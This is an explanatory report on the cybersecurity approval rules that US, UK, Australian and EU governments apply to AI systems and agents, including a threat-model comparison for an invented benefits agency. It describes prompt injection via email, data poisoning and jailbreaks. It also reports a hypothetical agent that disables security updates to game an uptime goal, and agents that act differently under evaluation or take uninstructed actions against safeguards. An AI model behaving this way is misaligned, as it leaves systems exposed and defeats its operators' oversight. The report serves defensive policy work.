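# Cybersecurity requirements for AI and autonomous systems in government

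## How government bodies approve information systems, and what a model changes

Cybersecurity requirements for AI in government are the rules a public agency must meet before it runs a system containing a machine-learning model, and for as long as the system stays in use. Governments wrote most of these rules before such models existed, for payroll databases, benefits websites and power plant control software. The rules rely on a named official, who reviews evidence about a system, decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and signs or refuses to sign its approval.

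The United States has written this arrangement down at greatest length. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which drafts security standards for federal agencies, calls its procedure the Risk Management Framework. The current edition is NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, requires agencies to follow it. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) sets out seven steps:

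1. Prepare: get the organisation ready, which includes naming the people responsible and deciding what counts as part of the system.
2. Categorise: rate the harm that would follow if the system's security failed.
3. Select: choose safeguards to match.
4. Implement: put the safeguards in place and write down how.
5. Assess: test whether they are there, work as intended and have the desired effect.
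6. Authorise: a senior official decides whether the system may run.
7. Monitor: keep checking the safeguards and the risks.

### Rating the harm

The rating determines how much protection a system gets. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, distinguishes three kinds of failure: loss of confidentiality (unauthorised disclosure of information), loss of integrity (unauthorised modification or destruction of information), and loss of availability (disruption of access to the information or the system).

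For each of these the agency estimates the damage. LOW means a limited adverse effect: the agency still does its main jobs, though noticeably less well. MODERATE means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or harm to people that does not threaten their lives. HIGH means a severe or catastrophic one, in which the agency can no longer perform one or more of its main functions, or people may die. The agency writes the result in a fixed notation, where SC stands for security category:

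```
SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}
```

Each kind of information in the system gets its own line, and the system then takes the highest value under each heading. One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. It holds live sensor readings and routine office records:

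```
SC sensor data            = {(confidentiality, NA),  (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}
SC administrative records = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW),  (availability, LOW)}
SC control system         = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}
```

The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to MODERATE, because disclosure of the system's internal workings would do more damage than disclosure of either kind of record. Finally, the highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall level. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, a short summary of the standard, includes a table showing that a system rated low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and high for availability is high-risk. The power plant's system is therefore rated high, regardless of how its office records are rated.

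FIPS 199 does not cover national security systems, and the Department of Defense (DoD) rates all its systems under a separate instruction, as DoD (2025) explains in its guide to tailoring security risk management for AI. According to Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026), the federal programme that approves commercial cloud services is replacing the low, moderate and high ratings with classes A to D, under rules that become mandatory in January 2027.

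### From controls to a signature

A bulletin issued a month after the standard describes the rating as the starting point for selecting controls (NIST, 2004). NIST (2024) defines a control as a countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system and its information, or that manages a privacy risk. Each control has a code in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. For instance, SI-7 covers software integrity checks, AU-6 covers the review of audit logs, and SI-4 covers monitoring. Systems with higher ratings generally need more controls.

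An overlay is a ready-made set of additions and changes to the catalogue's controls, for a whole class of systems that needs something different from the standard list. NIST is preparing one called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The owner of a single system can also depart from the standard list. DoD requires the owner to record each departure in the system's security plan, and any risk that the departure leaves open goes into a "plan of action and milestones", a running list of weaknesses still to fix.

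All of this depends on agreement about what the system is. The authorisation boundary settles that by enclosing everything that one authorisation covers. According to the NIST text reproduced in Rise8's *Policy*, the elements inside the boundary define the system and are generally under the same direct management, and agencies have some freedom in where to draw the boundary. When a defence AI system exchanges data with a system outside its boundary, DoD wants a written agreement describing the connection.

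An authorising official then signs the authorisation to operate, the decision that the system may run. By signing, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation, according to Tenable's *Security Authorization*, a security vendor's copy of an older NIST text. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and DoD security teams must review the controls at least once a year.

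Rachel Bondi, a chief technology officer at the US Navy's information warfare command, compared the framework to checking whether a building is up to code, and called much of it box-ticking, in an interview for Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026). Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) quotes DoD's own complaint that the framework relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes", and describes a five-phase construct meant to replace it. In February 2026 Federal News Network reported that DoD had yet to release the update, and in July DoD's online library still listed the old instruction. So the seven steps remain the best description of how a system gets permission to run.

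### What a model is, and where the fit fails

A model is the component of an AI system that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the label "truck" or a question into a paragraph. Programmers write a training procedure rather than the rules for doing this. The procedure works through many examples and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are close to the ones the programmers want. Anyone with a copy of the weights and fairly ordinary software to run them has the model.

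The infrastructure layer consists of the servers, cloud services, operating software and security tools that host the model. DoD compares this layer to a security wrapper that provides computing power and detects and responds to intrusions. The framework suits this layer well because its hardware and software are conventional. In defence practice, the infrastructure layer needs the authorisation to operate, and the model is assessed as a component in the same file.

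Some AI systems, called agents, choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as querying a database or sending email. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a typical agent as a language model (a model trained on text) combined with tools, outside data sources, a memory and a way of planning. The operator can give the agent a broad goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and let it choose the steps.

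A model is harder to take through the seven steps, first because it is harder to inspect. An assessor of conventional software can read the source code and find, for example, a line that lets any user delete records. A model's source code is short and reveals little about its behaviour, which comes from billions of numbers called weights. Researchers can interpret fragments of the weights, but nobody can yet read them as a full set of rules. Assessors therefore have to test the model from the outside, and the results may not be reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

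Language models create a different problem for the safeguards, because much of conventional security depends on keeping programs separate from data. An email stored in a database does nothing on its own, and if an attacker finds a way to make stored data run as a command, programmers can usually repair the flaw. A language model takes in its operator's instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker can put a sentence in the document that acts as an instruction (prompt injection). In the agencies' example, an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an agent that monitors the mailbox follows them and downloads malware. Access restrictions do not help much against this, because the agent is supposed to read the mail. Training data can also carry an attack (data poisoning), with effects that appear only later.

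Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different results on different days. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 200 attempts at a task, on average, and each attempt is independent. A tester who runs the task 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need roughly 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. An office that runs the task 10,000 times a day would have about 50 harmful results a day. Whether a safeguard "works as intended" therefore becomes a question of how often it fails, and an authorising official who receives only a pass or a fail is missing most of that information.

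The system may also change after it is approved. DoD lists several things that can alter an AI system in operation, including updates to training data, additional models and changes of technical approach. A patch to conventional software comes with a list of changed lines, but retraining can shift weights throughout the model, and better results on one task may come with worse results on another. Even so, DoD expects that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation. The security team has to check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and if the risk has changed, the system should go back for a new decision. This process seems workable as long as someone notices when the system changes.

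The rating itself has a less visible gap. FIPS 199 acknowledges in a footnote that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings. NIST left them out for simplicity, assuming that the information in a system gives an adequate worst case. That is reasonable for software that only stores and moves records, but an agent's worst case also depends on what it has permission to do. A careful assessor can close this gap by treating the agent's outputs and commands as information with their own integrity rating. DoD recommends that owners examine an AI system's outputs and reconsider its rating accordingly. The authorising official makes the final decision.

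AI does not need an entirely separate approval process. DoD applies the existing framework to it, with adjustments, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue against treating AI security as a separate discipline. They are probably right, because most of what lies inside the boundary is still servers, accounts and networks, which an attacker with a stolen administrator password can compromise without knowing anything about machine learning.

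### Protecting the model, and protecting the organisation from it

Agencies already have to keep attackers out of their systems. For an AI system, this means preventing anyone from stealing or altering the model's weights, corrupting the data it learns from or consults, or steering it through its inputs. A model adds the further duty of protecting the agency from the model itself. An attacker may have hijacked it, it may make a mistake such as classifying an ambulance as a truck, or it may carry out its assigned task in a way that nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make a similar distinction between threats to agentic systems and risks that arise from the systems' own behaviour.

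The duties overlap when an intruder hijacks an agent. The hijacking is a failure to protect the model, but the size of the loss depends on whether the agent could only read a single mailbox or could approve payments to suppliers.

A hypothetical case from the same guidance shows how an agency can protect a model well and still leave its systems exposed. An agency gives an agent the task of maximising a system's uptime. Security updates require restarts, which count as downtime, so the agent disables the updates. Uptime stays high, but the agency's servers accumulate known vulnerabilities that outsiders can exploit. The guidance calls this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. This can happen even if no one has tampered with the weights, the training data is clean, no hidden instruction has reached the agent, and it works from its own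 properly issued account.

FIPS 199's definitions fit this case poorly. NIST defines a loss of integrity as *unauthorised* modification, and the agent had permission to change the update settings. Nobody authorised this particular change for this particular reason, but an access control checks an account's permissions and has no information about why a change is made. The definition of a loss of availability does not require the disruption to be unauthorised, but the agent improved availability, at least until the first break-in.

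The reverse also happens. If a thief copies the weights of a model that can only sort photographs into folders, the agency has failed to protect the model, but the model is as harmless to the agency as before.

### Who counts as leadership

Leadership here means the officials who fund a system, accept its risk or can halt it. Engineers, testers and system owners assemble the evidence, but they do not accept the risk.

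The authorising official signs the authorisation to operate a system and can withhold it. In the NIST text on Tenable's site, this is a senior official who either oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the mission it supports. The official must be a federal employee because the government cannot delegate the decision to a contractor. DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough, but it allows only a limited authorisation with conditions if the evidence is incomplete. If testers find serious flaws that nobody can fix before deployment, the official can refuse authorisation, or grant it and justify the decision in the plan of action. The official can also accept an AI system that nobody monitors, given a written justification and a formal exception to policy.

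DoD's guide says that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This bears directly on the duty to protect the organisation from the model. The division of responsibility is sensible for a classifier with a mediocre error rate, but it is harder to apply to the uptime agent, whose performance fault causes a security problem. An official who reads the guide's statement narrowly could approve that system in good conscience despite that problem.

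The agency head has the widest responsibility. Federal law makes the head accountable for protecting the agency's systems, including those that contractors run for it. In practice, the head delegates individual authorisations but keeps the power to halt any agency system.

The chief information officer, who ranks below the agency head, signs rules that bind the whole agency. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that on 31 August 2026 Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, approved an instruction under which teams writing proprietary software may use only AI tools that have gone through the department's formal cybersecurity approval. Such a rule blocks a whole category of tools at once, without a decision on any single system.

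The chief information security officer runs the security programme, normally under the chief information officer, and sets the terms on which authorising officials work. DoD's chief information security officer signed its policy on continuous authorisation, which is for systems that can show active cyber defence and continuous monitoring, among other things. During an attack, this officer is commonly the one who recommends or orders disconnection.

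In the armed forces, a commander also decides whether a unit will rely on a system for a mission. An authorisation to operate permits this use but does not require it, so the commander can order the unit to stop using a system that is still authorised.

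## What laws and standards require of AI systems in government

The seven steps establish who approves a system and the order of the work, but not what the approving official should require of a model. Governments have begun to address this in documents with very different legal force. Unlike a statute, a technical standard is usually only advisory until a purchasing rule or an internal instruction refers to it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that NIST's catalogue of controls became compulsory for many contractors this way, through federal acquisition rules and through FedRAMP, the programme that approves commercial cloud services for agencies. Several of the standards written for AI are still drafts.

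### What Congress requires of the Defense Department

The most detailed binding rules are in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Secretary of Defense had 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and "associated governance" of AI systems and models. The policy has to address threats specific to machine learning, and Congress named seven:

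- Model serialization attacks: an attacker hides malicious code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when someone loads the file.
- Model tampering: an attacker alters the model itself, for example by changing its weights.
- Data leakage: sensitive information escapes through the system.
- Adversarial prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads.
- Model extraction: an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy.
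- Model jailbreaks: a user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions.
- Supply chain attacks: an attacker compromises a supplier's model, data or software before it reaches the department.

The department can add to the list. The policy must also cover staff training, security measures throughout a system's life cycle, the adoption of industry-recognised frameworks, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The training has moved forward, and Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported on the department's plans in November.

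Nearly everything in section 1512 concerns interference with models. For instance, its testing and monitoring standards aim to protect systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A DoD policy could satisfy every item in the section without addressing the uptime agent, which nobody had manipulated.

Section 1513 comes closer. In U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the stated aim is a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards "to mitigate risks to the Department of Defense from the use of such technologies". That wording is broad enough to include a model that does damage on its own. The framework must cover:

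- risks "posed to and by" the department's workforce, including insider threats
- training, from general awareness up to specialist expertise
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning
- tampering by adversaries
- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting, with an evaluation of commercial monitoring products

Most of these are again risks to the model. Congress also bases the required level of security on risk to the model, asking for protection in proportion to the harm that would follow if the technology were "stolen or tampered with". This approach suits an advanced model that a foreign intelligence service would like to copy, but it is poorly suited to an agent built on an ordinary commercial model. A thief would gain very little by stealing that model, but the agent could do a great deal of harm if it has permission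 to change settings on a thousand servers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but both are in section 1513. The difference matters to suppliers because section 1512 governs the department's own policy, while section 1513 extends to contractors.

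The framework covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI systems for DoD. Congress defined the covered technology broadly to include source code, weights, training data, the methods used to build a model and the software used to evaluate it. DoD must turn the framework into contract requirements that match each company's work, so a firm that only stores weights would face different rules from one that trains models. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Where feasible, DoD should design even this tier's requirements for software in general and add AI-specific components only where needed.

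### The duty to weigh delay

Before DoD imposes requirements on contractors, it must consider their costs. Congress specifically requires the Secretary to weigh the harm of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. Suppose a proposed test would catch a serious flaw in one out of every twenty suppliers' models but would delay every delivery by three months. DoD would have to compare the harm from the flaws with the harm from making the armed forces wait three more months for each system. The act gives no formula for this comparison and sets no minimum level of security that applies regardless of the result, though it does call for the trade-offs to be transparent.

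The result therefore depends on the priorities of whoever does the weighing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 says "speed wins" and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, take this as an early sign that the department will favor speed, and argue that Congress may have to press for a rigorous comparison. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, compares the act's binding security duties with the memorandum's "AI Model Parity" requirement, which aims to get new commercial models into use within 30 days of release. Any security assessment that takes longer than 30 days will conflict with that requirement.

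Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that cybersecurity is one area of AI safety where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes secure use. This agreement is plausible for theft and tampering, but it is less reassuring about a model's own mistakes, because "imperfect alignment" means roughly that a model does something other than what its operators intended.

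### Whether the department met its deadlines

The section 1512 policy and an update to Congress on section 1513 were due by 16 June 2026, when the 180 days ran out. A report on the department's AI security practices, including gaps in its safeguards and the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation, was due on 31 August. Three weeks before that deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still owed.

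There seems to be no public confirmation that DoD delivered the policy, the update or the report. This is weak evidence of missed deadlines, since the update and the report go to congressional committees and the act does not require the department to publish the policy. But contractors preparing bids have no public text to work from.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the section 1513 framework has no deadline. It compares the framework with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme for checking defence contractors' security, which began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and took years to finalise. Congress wants the new framework to extend existing programmes and names CMMC as one of them. But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase and began reviewing the programme's burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner.

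DoD issued one binding rule on AI in this period, the August instruction on AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk reports that it took effect on 8 September and that AI services used for proprietary software must meet the requirements in DoD's tailoring guide, which makes that guidance binding for such work. Developers must also treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. These provisions address harm that the model itself could cause, but only in software development.

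### Assessing the models themselves

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team drawn from across DoD, under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard assessment framework for AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. Section 1533 thus puts performance and security in the same assessment, whereas DoD's tailoring guide separates an authorising official's responsibility from a model's performance.

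The team was due to be set up by 1 June 2026 and has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. DoD must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system is major only if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is rated high-impact or whose compromise would have a serious adverse effect. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. And it must support military activities or the department's other functions, such as personnel management. Systems that are only for research or testing are exempt.

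The 500-user condition is the weak one because an agent may need hardly any users. Four people could supervise an agent that reroutes supplies for an entire command, and the definition would not cover it. Counting users makes sense for an office assistant, where more users mean more chances for something to go wrong. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, and they doubt that the timetable can keep pace with companies that release new models many times a year.

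The office in charge is also understaffed. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that only three of ten authorised positions for overseeing responsible AI were filled in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. These posts are in the Responsible AI Division, not the new team, but both groups answer to the same chief.

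### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is writing two kinds of document for AI. The broader one is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes the preliminary draft of 16 December 2025, which has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, the draft suggests a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the profile is not binding and adds to existing frameworks without replacing any, but that regulators may come to use it as a benchmark.

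The overlays are closer to what an assessor needs, because they adjust individual controls in the catalogue. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST (2026) intended to issue the overview and the predictive overlay as public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 2 December 2026 the project page still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, so the first drafts were at least five months late. The volume on agents is last in the planned order.

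The outline does show how an overlay will work. It covers two uses of predictive models, forecasting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' résumés, and gives eleven controls from the existing catalogue as examples. Five are in the standard selection for a system rated moderate, and the overlay adds explanation to them. Least privilege, for instance, now applies to models and agents as well as to people. An agency following the standard selection would have missed the other six, which include protection against exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data).

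NIST presents these as illustrations and asks whether the catalogue needs entirely new controls. It also assumes for now that every system is rated moderate, so an agency with a high-rated system will need to do further work.

One of the examples shows a limit of adapting old controls. To detect unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking a model's inputs for system-level commands, much as programmers already check website forms for database commands. This suits a maintenance model that takes in temperature and vibration readings, where a command looks out of place. But a prompt injection aimed at a language model can be an ordinary English sentence, which this check would often miss, so the overlay for generative AI will need another way to detect unauthorised commands.

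NIST renamed the overlay project on 20 October 2026, under the "Super Intelligence" order of 29 September. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the order covers official communications and non-statutory documents. Statutes such as the defence act keep the old term, and NIST has not changed its earlier publications. The rules still cover the same systems, but anyone looking for them has to search under both names.

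### Civilian agencies in the United States

Civilian agencies appear to have no rule as specific as section 1512. Their security duties come mainly from the general framework, and their main rules on AI concern its effects on the public. The Office of Management and Budget set out those AI rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and keep appropriate human oversight. If the system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver. National security systems are exempt.

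This is a duty to protect people from a model. An agent that only manages an agency's own servers could fall outside the memorandum because it may never make a decision about a member of the public.

FedRAMP authorisation covers the cloud service that hosts a model, but the agency must still authorise its own use. A hosting service can therefore be authorised even if the agency's AI agent has far too much access to internal records.

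More rules may follow. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Washington Examiner reports that the order rejects licensing of AI development. A presidential memorandum of 5 June set a 120-day deadline for updating national security agencies' procurement so that they can adopt new models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how the memorandum would fit with the slower work under section 1533.

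### The United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and broader in scope. Its thirteen principles run from the design of a system to the disposal of its data and model. Several concern familiar attacks. Under the code, developers and operators should also give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and monitor its behaviour. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, even when no attacker is involved. ETSI, a European standards body, built on the code in its standard EN 304 223, which is also voluntary, though a government buyer can write it into a contract.

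Australia includes controls for AI applications among those for other software in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information Security Manual*, which government policy requires most federal departments to apply. Under one control, developers of language-model applications are to address a list of ten weaknesses published by OWASP, a software security foundation. The list includes "excessive agency", which means that an application has more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

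Of the three, only the European Union has passed a statute specific to AI. Article 15 of its AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must withstand data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, and be as resilient as possible to their own errors and faults. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits and some police work. The duty falls mainly on the system's provider. The act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses.

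Agencies will get this protection later than the act originally required. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

### Does AI need its own rules?

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* makes a practical case for keeping AI inside existing frameworks. A model's security depends heavily on the infrastructure it runs on, many organisations already have people and procedures for the existing controls, and the risks can be managed with methods similar to those used for any software. NIST found all eleven examples in the overlay outline in a catalogue written for conventional systems, which supports this case. Congress took much the same view in section 1513, which requires DoD to draw on NIST's publications as far as possible.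 A separate regime could also take years to build, as the contractor certification programme did.

The case for separate AI rules starts with harms that conventional frameworks don't count as security failures. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions. NIST's report on the subject warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when agencies apply them to AI. In FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*, Michael Duffy, the White House official responsible for federal cybersecurity, said that existing policies do not account for the risks of the AI era, though he was mostly discussing faster attacks on agencies rather than agencies' own models.

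In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced the term "SI control incident" in their voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents. It refers to an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the source of a control incident, whereas it is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because those actions are instructed.

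NIST appears on both sides of this dispute, which suggests that the two positions are closer than they sound. Existing controls can provide much of the protection a model needs, once the right ones are chosen and adapted. They can also contain an agent by restricting its permissions or filtering its outputs. But an assessor applies them for that purpose only if the rules treat an authorised agent's bad decision as a security problem, and most older definitions do not. Changing those definitions while keeping a single approval process would meet the strongest objection without creating a second bureaucracy.

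### Where the gaps are

The table is current as of early December 2026. "To" means harm to the model, and "from" means harm from it. The last column shows where one of them dominates.

| Body | Document | Date | Legal force | Systems covered | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Defence act, section 1512 | Dec 2025 | Binds DoD | Defence AI systems and models | Mainly to |
| US Congress | Defence act, section 1513 | Dec 2025 | Binds DoD; will bind contractors through contract rules | AI that DoD acquires | Both in its aim, mainly to in its details |
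| US Congress | Defence act, section 1533 | Dec 2025 | Binds DoD; assessments due Jan 2028 | Major AI systems | Both |
| DoD | Instruction on AI-assisted software | Aug 2026 | Binds DoD | AI tools for writing software | Both |
| Office of Management and Budget | M-25-21 | Apr 2025 | Binds agencies | High-impact AI, except national security systems | From |
| FedRAMP | Cloud authorisation rules | Under revision | Binding for cloud services within its scope | Commercial cloud services | Mainly to |
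| NIST | Cyber AI Profile | Dec 2025 | Voluntary; preliminary draft | Any AI system | Mainly to |
| NIST | Control overlays | Outline, Jan 2026 | Unfinished | Five kinds of use | Mainly to, so far |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Incident practices | Oct 2026 | Voluntary | Agents in training and evaluation | From |
| UK government | AI cyber security code | Jan 2025 | Voluntary | AI systems generally | Both |
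| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Winter 2025–26 | Voluntary | AI models and systems | Both |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Information Security Manual | Regularly updated | Mandatory for most federal departments | Government systems | Mainly to |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 15 | 2024; applies from Dec 2027 | Binding once it applies | High-risk AI, except military and national security uses | Both |

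The rules already binding on agencies are strongest against theft, tampering and hostile inputs. Rules against harm caused by the model itself are mostly voluntary, not yet due, or limited to particular uses. An official approving an AI agent today can find good advice on restricting it, but the United States has no finished set of federal controls for agents.

Small military systems have the least coverage. The section 1533 assessment does not cover those with fewer than 500 users, and the civilian memorandum does not cover any that are national security systems. The AI Act would not fill this gap for an allied ministry of defence in Europe. Congress could lower the threshold in its next defence act, but the bill had not passed by mid-November 2026, and its future was uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In October, Vincent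 (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a separate Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with further voluntary guidance.

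## How deployment changes the threats to the same model

Security teams decide which attacks and accidents to plan for by writing a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what they want, what they can access and what the consequences would be. A threat model describes a deployment, meaning one AI model doing one job with particular data, permissions and users. If an agency gives the same AI model a second job, it needs a second threat model.

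Official practice partly reflects how deployment changes the threats to a model. NIST is dividing its control overlays by type of use, and the same language model could fall under several of them. DoD wants its organisations to store models in a secure catalogue so that different missions can find and reuse them. But an office must check that another office's approval evidence meets the security objectives of the new use before relying on it.

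### One model in a benefits agency

Consider an invented agency that pays housing and disability benefits. It has downloaded a published language model, whose weights anyone can obtain, and runs it on its own servers in three separate systems:

- Letter sorter (case A): the model reads each scanned letter from the public and gives it a label, such as "change of address" or "urgent hardship". The label puts the letter in a queue, and a clerk opens it and deals with it.
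- Staff assistant (case B): caseworkers ask questions such as "When did this claimant last report income?" and the model answers from the case files.
- Case agent (case C): the model reads letters and emails, updates the case records itself and emails the claimants.

Seven questions settle most of what belongs in each threat model.

1. Who can write to its inputs? Inputs are everything the model reads while it works, including attachments, retrieved files and results from other software.
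2. What can it read? The limit is whatever its account can open, which may be far more than the task needs.
3. What can it change? This covers records, settings and anything else that its tools can alter. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it does not establish which actions the agent may take there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out.
4. Where do its outputs go? A person who reads an output may catch a mistake, whereas a program usually acts on it at once.
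5. Who can query it or obtain its weights? Someone who can send it many inputs and see the results can practise an attack. Someone with a copy of the weights can practise without the agency noticing.
6. Does it learn in use? Learning includes retraining on new data, and also saved notes that the system reads again later.
7. How fast can a person intervene? The useful comparison is with the time it takes for a mistake to become irreversible.

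The benefits agency's answers differ on almost every line. The ratings, which use the FIPS 199 scale, and the outcomes are illustrative.

| Question | Letter sorter (A) | Staff assistant (B) | Case agent (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to its inputs? | Anyone who can post a letter | Caseworkers, and anyone whose letters are in the files | Anyone who can post a letter or send an email |
| What can it read? | One letter at a time | All case files | All case files and the shared mailbox |
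| What can it change? | A queue label | Nothing | Case records, including addresses and bank details |
| Where do its outputs go? | To a clerk | To the caseworker who asked | To the case database and any email address |
| Who can query it or obtain its weights? | The scanning team can query it; the weights are public | 600 caseworkers can query it; the weights are public | Anyone who emails it gets a reply; the weights are public |
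| Does it learn in use? | No | No | Its weights stay fixed, but it keeps notes on earlier cases |
| How fast can a person intervene? | Before the letter has any effect | Before acting on the answer | Until the evening payment run for a payment; never for a sent email |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | MODERATE, LOW, LOW | MODERATE, MODERATE, LOW | MODERATE, HIGH, MODERATE |
| Overall rating | MODERATE | MODERATE | HIGH |
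| Worst credible outcome | An urgent hardship claim waits for weeks in the wrong queue | Private details of many claimants leak, or staff refuse valid claims | Payments go to criminals across many cases, and private files leave by email |

The staff assistant reads text from untrusted sources, which a designer might overlook because only caseworkers type questions into it. The files it reads contain years of letters from the public, so anyone who has ever written to the agency may have put text in front of the model. The same problem arises with an internal database that takes entries from a public web form.

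The integrity ratings treat the model's labels, answers and commands as information in their own right. A wrong label delays a letter, which is a limited effect. A wrong answer can lead a caseworker to refuse a valid claim, which is serious for the claimant. Wrong commands from the agent could stop or redirect payments across the whole caseload, leaving the agency unable to pay benefits, one of its main functions. Confidentiality is MODERATE in every case because the letters and files hold medical and bank details. An agency that keeps the addresses of people hiding from violent relatives could reasonably choose HIGH.

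The sorter and the assistant have the same overall rating, so their owners would start from much the same list of controls. But an attacker who takes over the sorter through a letter can see only that letter, which the attacker wrote, while an attacker who takes over the assistant can open every file in the agency. An assessor who has the threat model would spend much more time on the assistant's access to files.

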